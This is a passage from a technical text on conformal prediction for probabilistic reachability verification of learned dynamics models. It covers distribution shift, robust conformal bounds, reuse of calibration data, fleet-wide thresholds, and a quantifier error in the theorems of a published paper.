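How much a new controller affects the surrogate's error depends on the type of surrogate. Some surrogates take the control inputs as given and predict how the machine responds, so a new controller matters only if it takes the machine to states where the surrogate is less accurate. Other surrogates, such as the quadcopter network, predict the whole flight from the initial state, with the old controller's behaviour built in. Their predictions don't change when the controller does, so any change the new controller makes to the flight appears as error.

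Replacing a simulator with hardware is usually the hardest change to assess, because both the dynamics and the noise may differ from those in the calibration runs.

### A test with new starting states and a new controller

Huang and colleagues tested how three ways of calibrating the same kind of tube respond to such changes. They used their five-variable linear system with Gaussian noise. Each state variable started between 0.9 and 1.1, and the control input stayed between 9.75 and 10.25. They used 100 trajectories for training and another 100 for calibration, drawing the initial states and inputs uniformly from these ranges. They set α = δ = 0.05.

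They then drew test trajectories in four ways. The first set followed the calibration distribution. The second started only at the 32 corners of the initial set. The third kept the uniform starts but replaced the random inputs with a feedback controller, which lowers the input when the state variables are too high and raises it when they are too low. The fourth and hardest test used a corner start and a constant input at one of its limits, chosen so that the noise-free trajectory ended as far as possible from the central one. All starts and inputs stayed within the assumed limits, and the noise distribution never changed.

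The table shows the share of test trajectories that stayed inside the tube at all steps, averaged over 20 calibration sets.

| Test trajectories | Calibrated on prediction error | Calibrated on distance from the nominal sets | Scaled box without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Corner starts | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
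| Extreme start and input | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The thresholds of the two methods that calibrate directly on the states depend on where the calibration trajectories went. Most of those trajectories ran well inside the nominal sets, so noise rarely pushed them out, and a small threshold was enough. Ordinary noise can push out a trajectory that runs along the edge of the sets. The prediction error, however, is the difference between a trajectory and its own prediction, which also moves to the edge when the trajectory does.

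In each of the four tests, between 97.7% and 98.1% of trajectories stayed within the prediction-error threshold, and almost all the others still remained inside the tube. With heavier-tailed Student-t noise, the tube contained at least 99.73% of trajectories in every test.

However, the test favours the prediction-error method. The real system and the surrogate were both linear, so the fitted model was probably very close to the truth and most of the prediction error was noise, which does not depend on the starting state or the controller. Their nonlinear test system had no control input, and they do not report changing its starting states. A linear model fitted to a nonlinear system can be accurate along the calibration trajectories but poor elsewhere, and a new controller might take the system into those regions.

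### Enlarging the threshold from q to q + 2ρ

Huang and colleagues also give a correction that extends the guarantee to every starting state in the initial set and every controller that respects the input limits, but they did not use it in the experiment.

Suppose the real system follows x_{t+1} = A\*x_t + B\*u_t + w_t, where w_t is random noise, and the surrogate uses the estimates A and B. Subtracting the prediction from the real state gives a rule for the residual:

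e_{t+1} = A\*e_t + (A\* − A)x̂_t + (B\* − B)u_t + w_t.

The residual starts at zero and follows a linear rule, so it is the sum of a noise part and a model part. The noise part comes only from w_t, and its distribution is the same for every starting state and controller. The model part comes from the two middle terms. It depends on the predicted states and the inputs, and would be zero if the estimates were exact.

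Let ρ be a bound on the model part, measured in the same standard deviations as the score. It must hold at every step, for all initial states in the initial set and all allowed inputs. Suppose two runs, one under the old conditions and one under the new, have the same noise, so their noise parts are identical. The score is the largest normalised residual, so adding the model part changes it by at most ρ in each run. The two scores therefore differ by at most 2ρ.

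If the old run's score is at most q, the new run's score is at most q + 2ρ. So if q covers a given share of runs under the old conditions, such as 95%, q + 2ρ covers at least that share under the new ones. The factor of two is needed because the model part might reduce the residual in the old run and increase it in the new one.

With q = 3.3 and ρ = 0.1, the corrected threshold is 3.5, an increase of only 6%. The correction is much less useful when model error makes up most of the residual. The tank has no noise, so its whole residual is model error, which is at most 1.42 degrees for any start between 9 and 11. The correction would raise the threshold from 1.40 to 4.24 degrees, but an engineer who knew ρ = 1.42 could instead inflate the interval by 1.42 and cover every run.

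Finding ρ is difficult because A\* and B\* are unknown. Huang and colleagues leave computing a bound from data to future work. A statistical confidence region for the two matrices would provide one, but it needs assumptions about the noise, and its failure probability would add to δ. Even a correct ρ doesn't cover stronger noise or a machine whose dynamics differ from those of the machine that supplied the data.

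### When the threshold changes the controller

Sometimes calibration leads to a new controller. Suppose an engineer records runs of a self-driving car with an initial controller and computes a threshold that covers the errors in predicting pedestrians' movements in 95% of runs. The engineer then makes the car keep at least that much extra distance from pedestrians. The pedestrians now react to a more cautious car, so the prediction errors have a different distribution, and the threshold may no longer cover 95% of runs. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because a change to the controller causes it.

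*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles a change of controller by enlarging the threshold q in proportion to the size of the change. It assumes a constant β that limits how strongly the other agents' movements respond to the change. If the old and new controllers differ by at most D, the prediction error grows by at most βD, so the new safety margin r must be at least q + βD. But a larger r makes the new controller differ more from the old one, which increases D, so the engineer has to find a margin large enough to cover the change it causes.

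*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset and assumes a bound on how much the score can increase between any two controllers from the same initial state. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to groups of agents whose margins affect one another. Both methods require a bound on how the system responds to a controller it has not yet run, as the linear correction requires ρ.

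### Robust conformal inference

A more general approach, robust conformal inference, assumes only that the new distribution of scores is close to the old one, without specifying what changed. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed it in *Robust Validation* (2020), and Hashemi and colleagues applied it to reach tubes in 2024.

The main measure of closeness between the calibration and deployment distributions is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is at most τ, the probability that the score stays within the threshold falls by at most τ. A threshold that covers 95% of calibration runs therefore covers at least 95% − τ of deployed runs. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for both marginal and training-conditional coverage.

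To keep a miscoverage of α after the shift, the engineer calibrates with a smaller one. Hashemi and colleagues use

working miscoverage = 1 − (1 + 1/n)(1 − α + τ).

For α = 0.10, τ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 1.001 × 0.95, or about 0.049. The threshold becomes the 49th largest calibration score instead of the 100th. The simple argument above would allow the 50th, so the factor 1 + 1/n makes the threshold slightly more conservative than necessary. For a training-conditional guarantee with δ = 0.05, the binomial rule with 0.05 in place of 0.10 gives the 39th largest score.

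As τ approaches α, the engineer needs more and more data. With α = 0.10, a finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration runs for τ = 0, 19 for τ = 0.05 and 99 for τ = 0.09. Once τ reaches α, no amount of data gives a finite threshold. A distribution within distance τ of the old one could give a fraction τ of runs errors above any given threshold. If τ = α, those runs make up the entire fraction allowed to exceed the threshold, so the threshold would have to cover every possible run of the old system.

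Hashemi and colleagues tested the method by increasing the noise in simulated systems and accepting lower coverage targets. The table shows how many of 300,000 new runs stayed within the threshold.

| System | Assumed τ | Measured distance | Target | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise variance × 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 70.86% | 88.58% |
| Quadcopter, noise variance × 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 49.64% | 80.50% |
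| Unstable oscillator, more noise | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 55.73% | 95.87% |

All three thresholds missed their targets by a wide margin without the correction but exceeded them with it, because extra noise is not the worst change that the distance permits. In the first test, the corrected threshold covered 95% of the original runs, and its coverage fell by about 6 percentage points under the extra noise, although the measured distance allowed a drop of 14. The quadcopter tubes contained all 10,000 flights checked, even without the correction, but only 56.52% of the oscillator's runs stayed inside its uncorrected tube.

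### What different distances allow

Total variation distance can be large even when every score changes only slightly. In the tank example, the errors are spread evenly over a range about 0.26 degrees wide. If a draught increases every error by 0.05 degrees, the total variation distance is about 0.19. With α = 0.05, robust conformal inference then gives no finite threshold, although raising the threshold from 1.40 to 1.45 degrees would be enough to account for the draught.

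The ∞-Wasserstein distance suits this kind of change better. It is the smallest r for which the old and new scores can be paired so that no pair differs by more than r. In the tank example, r is 0.05, and the corrected threshold is q + r. The 2ρ correction works in the same way. Total variation is more suitable when most runs stay the same but a few become much worse.

The distance also depends on whether the engineer compares trajectories or scores. In the test with corner starts, the new initial states had probability zero under the calibration distribution, so the total variation distance between the two sets of trajectories was 1, the largest possible value. But the distance between their prediction-error scores was probably small, since those scores hardly depended on the initial state. Reducing each run to a score can never increase the total variation distance, and a well-chosen score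 can reduce it greatly.

If only the distribution of initial states changes, and the engineer knows the new one, there is no need to assume a distance between the two. Suppose the tank will always start between 10.5 and 11 degrees, with every temperature in that range equally likely. The engineer can keep only the calibration runs that started in that range, about 25 of the 100, and use their largest error as the threshold for α = 0.05. More generally, the engineer can weight each calibration run by how much more likely its initial state is under the new distribution than under the old one. Weighting cannot work for the corner starts, because no calibration run started at a corner.

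A change in the machine itself is harder to detect. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes that observed inputs can reveal a shift in the inputs, but a shift in the response to given inputs is "not identifiable" from them. A drone's launch records would show that its starting positions have changed, but not that a worn propeller makes it respond differently.

### Where τ would come from

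Hashemi and colleagues write that τ is usually not known in advance but can be estimated from data. In their experiments, they compared 300,000 trajectories from the original and shifted systems. This was possible because the "real" system was also a simulation, with extra noise they had chosen. At five seconds per flight, 300,000 real quadcopter flights would take more than 17 days of continuous flying.

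An engineer with that many real flights would not need τ, because they could serve as calibration data. Even a few would be more useful for checking the threshold directly than for estimating τ. By the holdout method, 59 real flights without a violation would confirm 95% coverage with 95% confidence. This test estimates only one probability, whereas total variation compares the two distributions over every possible event.

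Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, give an example of how large τ can be for a modest physical change. They simulated a swarm of five drones and lowered its reference speed by less than 2%, from 6 to 5.9. From 800 runs at the original speed and 500 at the lower speed, they estimated the distributions of several scores and set τ to the largest distance between them, 0.172. A finite threshold existed at the α = 0.2 they used, but would not have existed at α = 0.05 or 0.10.

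Part of the 0.172 may be sampling error, since two finite samples from the same distribution also differ. When Zhao and colleagues scored the whole swarm instead of one drone, the estimates were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for swarms of five, seven and ten, which would also rule out α = 0.05. They made these estimates to validate their algorithms, and they suggest treating τ as an adjustable safety margin when it is unknown. That is reasonable, but the resulting probability is then conditional on an unmeasured value of τ.

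Some applications set τ close to α. In their 2025 work on principal component analysis, Hashemi and colleagues verified a car powertrain model with 27 state variables, using α = 0.05 and τ = 0.04. Allowing for the shift used up most of the allowed miscoverage, so they had to calibrate for a miscoverage of about 0.01. If the true distance were 0.06 instead of 0.04, the guaranteed coverage would fall from 95% to about 93%.

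An estimated distance is most useful when the engineer can transfer it to conditions without data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Environments Shift* for a vehicle moving among other agents. They describe the surroundings by a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density, and train a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for each value of that quantity. They then measure how far the artificial errors are from real ones and enlarge the threshold accordingly. For a condition without data, they pool data from the most similar conditions.

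They tested this in a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten environments, five of which supplied training data for the generative model. The enlarged thresholds reached the 90% coverage target in all ten environments. Artificial errors alone were not enough, and some runs ended in collisions when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. Replanning during the run prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate would not have shown that the error bound was valid.

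Transferring the error bound from calibration to deployment relies on similar conditions producing similar errors. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for learned dynamics by requiring the total variation distance between error distributions to be at most a constant times the distance between the corresponding states and inputs. The constant is also assumed, and one chosen for open air would be too small for a drone that descends to just above the ground, where its own downwash changes the forces on it within a short distance.

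## Using the same calibration data more than once

The error bound can fail even when new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Conformal prediction assumes that the engineer chose the surrogate, the score and α before looking at the calibration data. An engineer might look earlier, for example to tune the score, compare surrogates, or retrain after a failed verification, and each of these can make the threshold too small.

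### What the engineer has to settle first

The coverage proof needs one fixed function to compute all n+1 scores. If the calibration runs influenced the choice of function, their scores tend to be lower than the new run's.

Training on the calibration data is the extreme case. A network large enough to memorise the calibration runs predicts each of them perfectly, so every score is zero and q = 0. Inflating the surrogate's tube by q then adds nothing, and the real system may leave the tube on almost every new run. Smaller leaks are easier to miss, because an engineer might only stop training when the calibration error is lowest, or compute the score's scaling factors from the calibration runs.

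Selecting a surrogate by its calibration threshold lowers coverage even if no surrogate was trained on the calibration data. Suppose ten surrogates have the same error distribution, and their errors on any given run are independent. The engineer calibrates all ten on the same 19 runs with α = 0.05 and keeps the one with the smallest threshold. That surrogate is no more accurate than the others, but its calibration scores happened to be low, so its threshold covers only about 86% of new runs on average. With 999 calibration runs, the average would be about 93.9%, because the ten thresholds would differ little. Real surrogates tend to have large errors on the same runs, which makes the loss of coverage smaller.

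The engineer can revise the reachability proof as often as necessary. A shorter time step or a tighter set representation doesn't change any score, so the event E and its probability stay the same. If an inflated tube touches an obstacle, it makes sense to tighten the proof before retraining the surrogate, because retraining changes the scores and requires a new threshold.

### Tuning the score on separate runs

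In their formal definition of state-dependent bounds, Waite and colleagues choose the regions by minimizing a loss on the same data set that supplies the error bounds, which would break the guarantee. They avoided this in their experiment by using 500 of their 2,000 calibration runs, picked at random, to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to set the bounds. Regions of equal size need no tuning, so for those they used all 2,000 runs to set the bounds.

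Geng and colleagues also kept the data separate in their 2025 follow-up. They used the same split for the mountain car, and 1,000 runs for each purpose for the racing car. For the racing car, they tried every way of dividing a given number of cuts between the two position coordinates and kept the layout with the lowest loss. They could compare any number of layouts at this stage because they didn't use the runs that set the bounds.

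Reusing the calibration data to choose the number of regions is more problematic. Geng and colleagues report twelve solutions for the mountain car, with two to seven regions and either equal or variable shares of α. The size of each solution's reachable sets depends on the 1,500 runs that set its bounds, so an engineer who deploys the solution with the smallest sets has also used those runs to choose among the twelve.

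The effect is probably small with this much data. On 2,000 further test runs, the twelve solutions covered between 94.7% and 96.1%, and the one with the smallest total set size covered 95.2%. Sampling variation in the test alone has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so these figures don't reveal any loss from selection.

The test runs also provide a valid guarantee for the chosen solution. Its coverage of 95.2% means about 96 violations in 2,000 runs, so the holdout method bounds the violation probability at 5.7% with 95% confidence. Choosing by set size doesn't affect this bound, because the set sizes don't depend on the test runs. But if the engineer rejected a solution because of its test coverage, the test runs would become selection data too.

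*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* also uses separate runs to choose the score weights. But for each competing control policy, the paper's graphs show whichever of the union bound and the weighted score certified more safety. This gives the competitors an advantage over the paper's own method. Anyone who relied on the better of the two results would have to halve the failure probability allowed for each.

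The same graphs show the certified safety for each horizon, so a reader may use them to pick the longest horizon with an acceptable value, which is also selection. The engineer can avoid this by calibrating a single score over the longest horizon considered, because a bound on the whole run also covers every shorter part of it.

### Setting the error rate from the observed violations

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), by Albert Lin and Somil Bansal, deals with reachable tubes computed by a neural network. In their 2026 comparison of methods, Dietrich and colleagues write that Lin and Bansal incorrectly used the number of observed violations to define the conformal error rate α. This is a mistake because the engineer has to fix α before seeing the data, and it is one of those that Coppola and Mazo identified.

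Unlike the other method, the holdout method can use the number of violations, because the reachable set stays the same whatever the count and a formula fixed in advance turns each possible count into a bound. The bound is wrong only if the count is at or below a single cutoff, which depends on the true violation probability. The formula ensures that this happens with probability at most δ.

Conformal prediction moves the boundary of the set slightly inward, by an amount that depends on the data. If k samples violate the original set, the matching conformal threshold is the (k+1)-th largest score, which belongs to the sample inside the set that is closest to the boundary.

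Suppose there are 100 samples, δ = 0.05, and one violation. The binomial formula gives a bound of 4.7%, which is a valid holdout bound for the original set but not for the smaller one. If the true violation probability of the original set is 2.9%, an engineer who always applies the formula to the smaller set makes a false claim for 8.6% of data sets, more than the 5% that δ allows.

If the tube does not change and the reported number is the binomial bound for the observed count, the mistake affects only the derivation, and the number is still correct as a holdout bound.

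Dietrich and colleagues repair the conformal argument with a union bound. A set of n samples can contain from 0 to n violations, so there are n+1 possible counts. They allow the statement for each count a failure probability of δ/(n+1), so all the statements hold together with confidence 1−δ. The engineer can then look at the data and use the statement for the count that occurred.

They measured the cost on an oscillating system with δ = 10⁻⁹, averaging over 50 trials.

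| Samples | Holdout bound | Corrected conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The increase is modest partly because δ was already small. With 100 samples, δ = 0.05 and one violation, the correction roughly doubles the bound, from 4.7% to 9.6%. The correction is also very cautious, since it allows for a false-claim rate of up to 101 times δ, while the rate in the example above was less than twice δ.

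Moving the boundary gained little in this experiment. With 1,500 samples, the adjusted sets had volumes between 19.1 and 19.7, compared with 19.5 for the original. An engineer who is satisfied with the original set can keep it and use the holdout bound without correction.

### Retraining until the proof succeeds

The one-dimensional surrogate from earlier stays below its unsafe limit for any trajectory threshold under 0.32. Suppose an engineer calibrates it with 59 runs and α = δ = 0.05, so the threshold is the largest score. If the threshold is 0.32 or more, verification fails, and the engineer trains a different network and tests it on the same 59 runs, making up to 20 attempts.

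A surrogate whose error exceeds 0.32 in slightly more than 5% of runs ought to fail. It passes only if none of the 59 runs shows such an error, which has probability of about 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If 20 such surrogates passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%. Their results are not independent because they share the same runs, but by the union bound, the chance is at most 97%.

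The correction is simple if the engineer and the training procedure learn nothing from the calibration data except whether each attempt passed. The loop can then produce only 20 different surrogates, one for each possible number of earlier failures. The calibration data determine where the loop stops but don't affect the surrogates themselves, so a union bound over all 20 covers whichever one the engineer ends up with.

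| Guarantee | Minimum runs, one attempt | Minimum runs, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Training-conditional, α = δ = 0.05 | 59 | 117 |
| Marginal, α = 0.05 | 19 | 399 |

For the training-conditional guarantee, the engineer divides δ by 20. The number of runs only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of δ. For the marginal guarantee, the engineer has to divide α itself by 20, and the number of runs grows about twentyfold.

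An engineer who wants the marginal guarantee can use less data by deriving it from the training-conditional one. With α = 0.045 and a total δ of 0.005 across the 20 attempts, a new run exceeds the chosen threshold with probability at most 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05. This takes 181 calibration runs instead of 399.

Reusing calibration data requires many more runs when the engineer gets more detailed feedback. Suppose that after each failure, the engineer also learns which of ten sections of the tube caused it, and retrains the network in response. There are then ten possible versions of the second surrogate, 100 of the third, and about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ across all 20 attempts. The union bound has to cover every version that the data could have led to, even though the engineer trains only one at each attempt. The training-conditional guarantee requires 914 runs. Dividing α by the number of versions would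 require over 10²⁰ runs. If the engineer studies the individual calibration errors, the number of possible versions is practically unlimited, and the union bound gives no useful guarantee.

If the engineer records new runs for every attempt, detailed feedback from earlier attempts doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the new runs are independent of everything the engineer has learned so far. The number of attempts still matters because the engineer stops at the first success, which may be due to a lucky set of runs. For 20 attempts with 117 new runs each, the total could reach 2,340 runs.

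If there is no limit on the number of attempts, the engineer can allow attempt j a failure probability of δ/(j(j+1)). These probabilities never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. With α = δ = 0.05, the first attempt needs 72 runs and the twentieth needs 177.

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) uses a retraining loop for controllers that act on camera images. These controllers are too complex for a reachability tool, so the method trains small networks to imitate them using physical variables such as position and speed. It then computes reachable sets for the small networks and uses conformal prediction to bound how far their behaviour differs from the controllers'. If the difference is too large in some region, the method divides the region and retrains for closer imitation. If the difference is acceptable but the proof still fails, it retrains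 for a smoother network, which usually gives tighter reachable sets.

Each pass through the loop draws new calibration runs but uses the same α, however many passes there are. This may be a problem, depending on why the loop ends. As printed, the loop continues until the computing resources are exhausted, then returns the last pass's results. If the engineer fixes the number of passes in advance, the last pass's calibration runs influence neither the networks nor the stopping point, so the usual guarantee holds for those results.

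However, Geng and colleagues also describe repeating the process as needed, and a user would naturally stop once the proof succeeds. They used 60 runs per region with α = 0.05, so the threshold is the third-largest score. Suppose that in 10% of runs, a network's error is larger than the proof can tolerate. The network has a 5.3% chance of passing on any one set of 60 runs, but a 66% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

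### Splitting the data or accounting for reuse

The simplest remedy is to do all the tuning on one set of runs and keep another set for a single final calibration. If verification then fails, the engineer can try again only with new runs or with a share of δ set aside beforehand.

In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) show how the split between design and holdout data affects the result. They used some of their 3,000 samples of an oscillating system to design a reachable set and applied the holdout method to the rest with δ = 10⁻⁹.

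| Samples for design | Samples for testing | Bound on violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% |

Ten design samples produce a set that is much too small, so most test samples fall outside it. Ten test samples are too few for a strong claim at this confidence level, because even if all ten fall inside the set, the upper bound on the probability of falling outside it is 87.4%. The exact split matters little between these extremes. Choosing the best split after seeing the results is a form of selection, but correcting for it by multiplying δ = 10⁻⁹ by the number of splits barely changes the bound.

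They compared these results with wait-and-judge, a form of scenario optimization that uses all 3,000 samples both to design the set and to bound its violation probability. Wait-and-judge accounts for this reuse by counting the samples whose removal would change the solution, and the bound gets weaker as that count grows. It gave a bound of 3.5%, nearly twice that of the best split. It also took 22 minutes instead of 10 to 15 seconds, because the computer had to solve the problem again with each sample removed in turn. For a quadrotor, wait-and-judge gave a bound of 5.1% after five and a half hours, while the best split gave 1.9% in under a minute.

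Reusing the data can reduce the number of runs needed when the engineer adjusts only a few numbers. Suppose the error box has a separate half-width for each of six state variables, and the engineer chooses the smallest box that contains every error in the data. The scenario formula that Dietrich and colleagues quote in their 2026 paper then requires B(5) ≤ δ, where B is the binomial sum from earlier. With α = δ = 0.05, 208 runs are enough both to choose the six widths and to guarantee them. Setting six separate thresholds with a union bound would take 573 runs.

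The engineer could also split the same 208 runs, using 149 to choose the scaling factors and 59 to calibrate a single score. This gives the same guarantee and works for any method of choosing the factors.

The engineer can also look at every score before choosing q by using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds simultaneously for every threshold. With confidence 1−δ, the true share of runs above any threshold exceeds the observed share by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this allowance is 3.9 percentage points. Vovk's bound gives the same allowance, but only for a single α chosen in advance.

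This bound is a poor choice when the error probability δ is small. With 1,500 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, the allowance alone is 8.3 percentage points, whereas the union bound over counts gave a total of 2.80%. The bound also covers only the choice of threshold. If the engineer also chooses among ten surrogates, they have to divide δ by ten, which raises the allowance for 1,000 runs from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points.

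The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, limits how much the engineer learns about the held-out data from each test. It runs each test on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results roughly agree, the engineer sees only the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. Otherwise the engineer sees the held-out result with random noise added.

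Adding noise to each answer hides the influence of any single run, so the same data can be used to answer many questions, even when each question depends on earlier answers. The noise also adds a margin of error to every answer. With a few hundred runs and a target miscoverage of 5%, that margin would probably be larger than the target, so a final set of runs that have not been used before is likely to be more useful.

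### One threshold for a whole fleet

An engineer who avoids all these mistakes may still apply one threshold to many machines. Suppose a manufacturer calibrates once, with 100 runs and the standard rule for α = 0.05, and installs the threshold in 1,000 drones. If those 100 runs happened to contain few large errors, the threshold is too low for every drone.

On average, about 50 of the 1,000 drones will break the error bound on their first flight. The standard deviation of this number would be about 7 if each drone had its own calibration runs, but it is about 23 with a shared threshold. For one calibration set in twenty, the manufacturer should expect 89 or more drones to break the bound.

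The shared threshold links the outcomes even if the flights have no physical connection. Before any flights, the chance that a given drone breaks the bound is 5/101, or 5.0%. If one drone breaks it, the chance for the next rises to 6/102, or 5.9%, because the failure is evidence that the threshold is low. The manufacturer therefore cannot treat the flights as independent when working out how many failures to expect.

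Training-conditional coverage suits this situation better, because it applies to the threshold that all the drones share. If that threshold is too low, it is too low for every drone, so the manufacturer may want a δ much smaller than 0.05.

Regular recalibration limits how long an invalid threshold stays in use, but each recalibration could also produce another one. Suppose the manufacturer recalibrates with new runs every month for five years and wants all 60 thresholds to be valid with 95% confidence. Each calibration can then have a δ of only 1/1,200, which requires at least 139 runs a month instead of 59.

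## How combined guarantees are misread as certain

Readers can mistake a combined guarantee for a stronger claim than the mathematics supports, even when the calibration is correct and the deployed system matches it. The reachability proof covers every run of the surrogate, and it is easy to describe the real system in the same words, although the combined guarantee covers only most of its runs.

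### Most runs and all runs

The joining step gives a probability for one random run: "a random run stays in the tube with probability at least 95%." The claim "with probability at least 95%, the tube contains all runs" sounds similar but is much stronger. With x₀ for the starting state, the two claims are

P(the run from x₀ stays in the tube) ≥ 0.95, where x₀ is random, and

P(for every x₀, the run from x₀ stays in the tube) ≥ 0.95.

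Logicians call phrases such as "for every" quantifiers, so replacing the first claim with the second is a quantifier swap.

In the example where the surrogate multiplies its state by 0.9, the state starts between 0.8 and 1.2, and a threshold of 0.1 gives an inflated tube from 0.62 to 1.18 after one step. Suppose the real system's error is at most 0.1 for 97% of starts but 0.5 for the 3% above 1.188. If starts are uniformly random, at least 97% of runs stay in the tube, so the first claim is true. But a run that starts at 1.19 leaves the tube and reaches 1.57 after one step, above the unsafe limit of 1.4. The second claim is false because the true reachable set includes this run and so certainly leaves the tube.

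The second claim is still false if the probability is taken over the calibration data. The tube would contain all runs if the threshold were 0.5. With 100 calibration runs and α = 0.05, that happens only if at least five runs start above 1.188, which has a probability of about 18%. With 1,000 runs, at least 50 would have to start there, and the probability falls to about 0.04%. More data makes the second claim less likely to hold because the threshold gets closer to the 95th percentile of the errors, which is below the largest 3%.

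In the example, the missed states are the only unsafe ones, so the certificate is incorrect. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* warns about this kind of incorrect certificate.

### The swap in a published theorem

The quantifier swap occurs in *Bridging Dimensions*, which Geng and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024. Their method trains small networks to imitate image-based controllers and bounds the difference between the two in one of two ways. The trajectory bound limits the distance between their trajectories and is used to widen the reachable sets after they are computed. The action bound limits the difference between their control commands and is used to widen the small network's output at every step.

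They define both bounds correctly. For a random start, the difference stays within the bound over the whole run with probability at least 1−α. But in Theorem 1 they claim that, with probability at least 1−α, the inflated tube contains the image-based controller's entire reachable tube, which includes the runs from all starts. They make the same claim for the action bound in Theorem 2. The distribution of starts still appears in the formulas, but the event whose probability they bound no longer involves a random start.

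The swap happens in one sentence of the appendix proof of Theorem 1. The proof takes a new random start, whose run stays within the bound with probability at least 1−α. Geng and colleagues then argue that if the differences between trajectories satisfy this confidence level, so does the reachable set containing all the trajectories. The example above shows that this does not follow. The rest of the argument does support the weaker claim that a run from a random start stays in the inflated tube with probability at least 1−α.

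The method divides the initial set into small cells and marks a cell safe if its inflated reachable set ends inside the goal. Theorem 3 claims that, with probability at least 1−α, every cell marked safe is truly safe. This claim repeats the swap and adds a second problem, because different parts of the initial set have separately calibrated thresholds.

For one of their test systems, a pendulum, Geng and colleagues calibrated 64 regions separately, each with α = 0.05. A random run starts in exactly one region and fails with probability at most 5% whichever region that is, so a claim about one random run needs no union bound. In the work of Waite and colleagues, a single run can pass through several regions, so they divide α.

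A claim about all 64 regions together does need a union bound. Suppose one new run starts in each region. The failure probabilities add up to 64 × 0.05 = 3.2, which exceeds 1, so the union bound guarantees nothing. If each run had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, all 64 would stay within their bounds only 3.8% of the time.

The proof of Theorem 3 relies on independence between the regions to keep the overall probability at 1−α, but independence would reduce it to (1−α)⁶⁴. A related proof, for several imitating networks, uses the union of the regions' events. This gives the probability that at least one region's tube is correct, but the theorem requires every tube to be correct.

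To guarantee with 95% probability that 64 runs, one from each region, all stay within their bounds, the engineer would need α = 1/1,280 for each region. This takes at least 1,279 calibration runs per region, compared with the 60 that Geng and colleagues used. Even then, the guarantee would cover 64 random runs and not every possible start.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on random samples from a fixed distribution "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification". A later paper by Waite and colleagues, which shares two authors with *Bridging Dimensions*, correctly states its theorem for one random run.

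### What the benchmarks measured

Geng and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum towards upright, driving the mountain car up its hill, and balancing a pole on a cart. The method had to verify that the system would be in its goal set after 30 steps for the pendulum, 60 for the mountain car and 20 for the pole. To estimate which cells were truly safe, they simulated ten runs from random starts in each cell and counted the cell as safe if all ten reached the goal.

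The table gives the results with several imitating networks per task. Precision is the share of cells marked safe that passed the simulation test.

| Task | Truly safe cells verified, trajectory bound | Precision | Truly safe cells verified, action bound | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 79.4% | 99.85% | 40.5% | 99.97% |
| Mountain car | 72.1% | 97.93% | 26.6% | 100.00% |
| Cart and pole | 74.5% | 100.00% | 72.4% | 100.00% |

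A purely conformal method using the same data verified 65.6%, 46.9% and 67.0% of the truly safe cells. Combining the trajectory bound with reachability analysis therefore verified more cells on every task.

The event in Theorem 3 is that every cell marked safe is safe, which requires a precision of exactly 100%. Geng and colleagues interpret the theorem as guaranteeing a precision of at least 95%, and all their results met this target. However, precision was below 100% in seven of the twelve results they report for their method, which cover three tasks, two kinds of bound, and either one imitating network or several.

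If each result had at least a 95% chance of containing no error, the expected number of results with errors would be at most 0.6. The probability that seven or more had errors would then be at most 0.6/7, or about 8.6%, even if the results depended on each other. The lowest precision was 96.2%, for the mountain car with one network and the trajectory bound. In that test, well over 100 cells marked safe contained a starting point from which the simulated car missed its goal.

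The correct conformal guarantee does not imply 95% precision either. It limits the share of failures among all starts, but a user cares about the starts in cells marked safe. With one network and the action bound, the method marked only about 2% of the pendulum's cells as safe. Up to 5% of all starts may break the error bound, and these could in principle include every start in the cells marked safe. In general, if a share v of all starts lies in cells marked safe, up to a share α/v of those starts may fail.

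The measured precision in that pendulum test was 100.00%, so the worst case did not occur. High precision is good evidence that the method works on these tasks, but the evidence comes from the simulations rather than Theorem 3. The simulations can also miss failures, since a cell in which 5% of starts fail has a 60% chance of passing all ten runs.

### A failure rate is not a promise about one run

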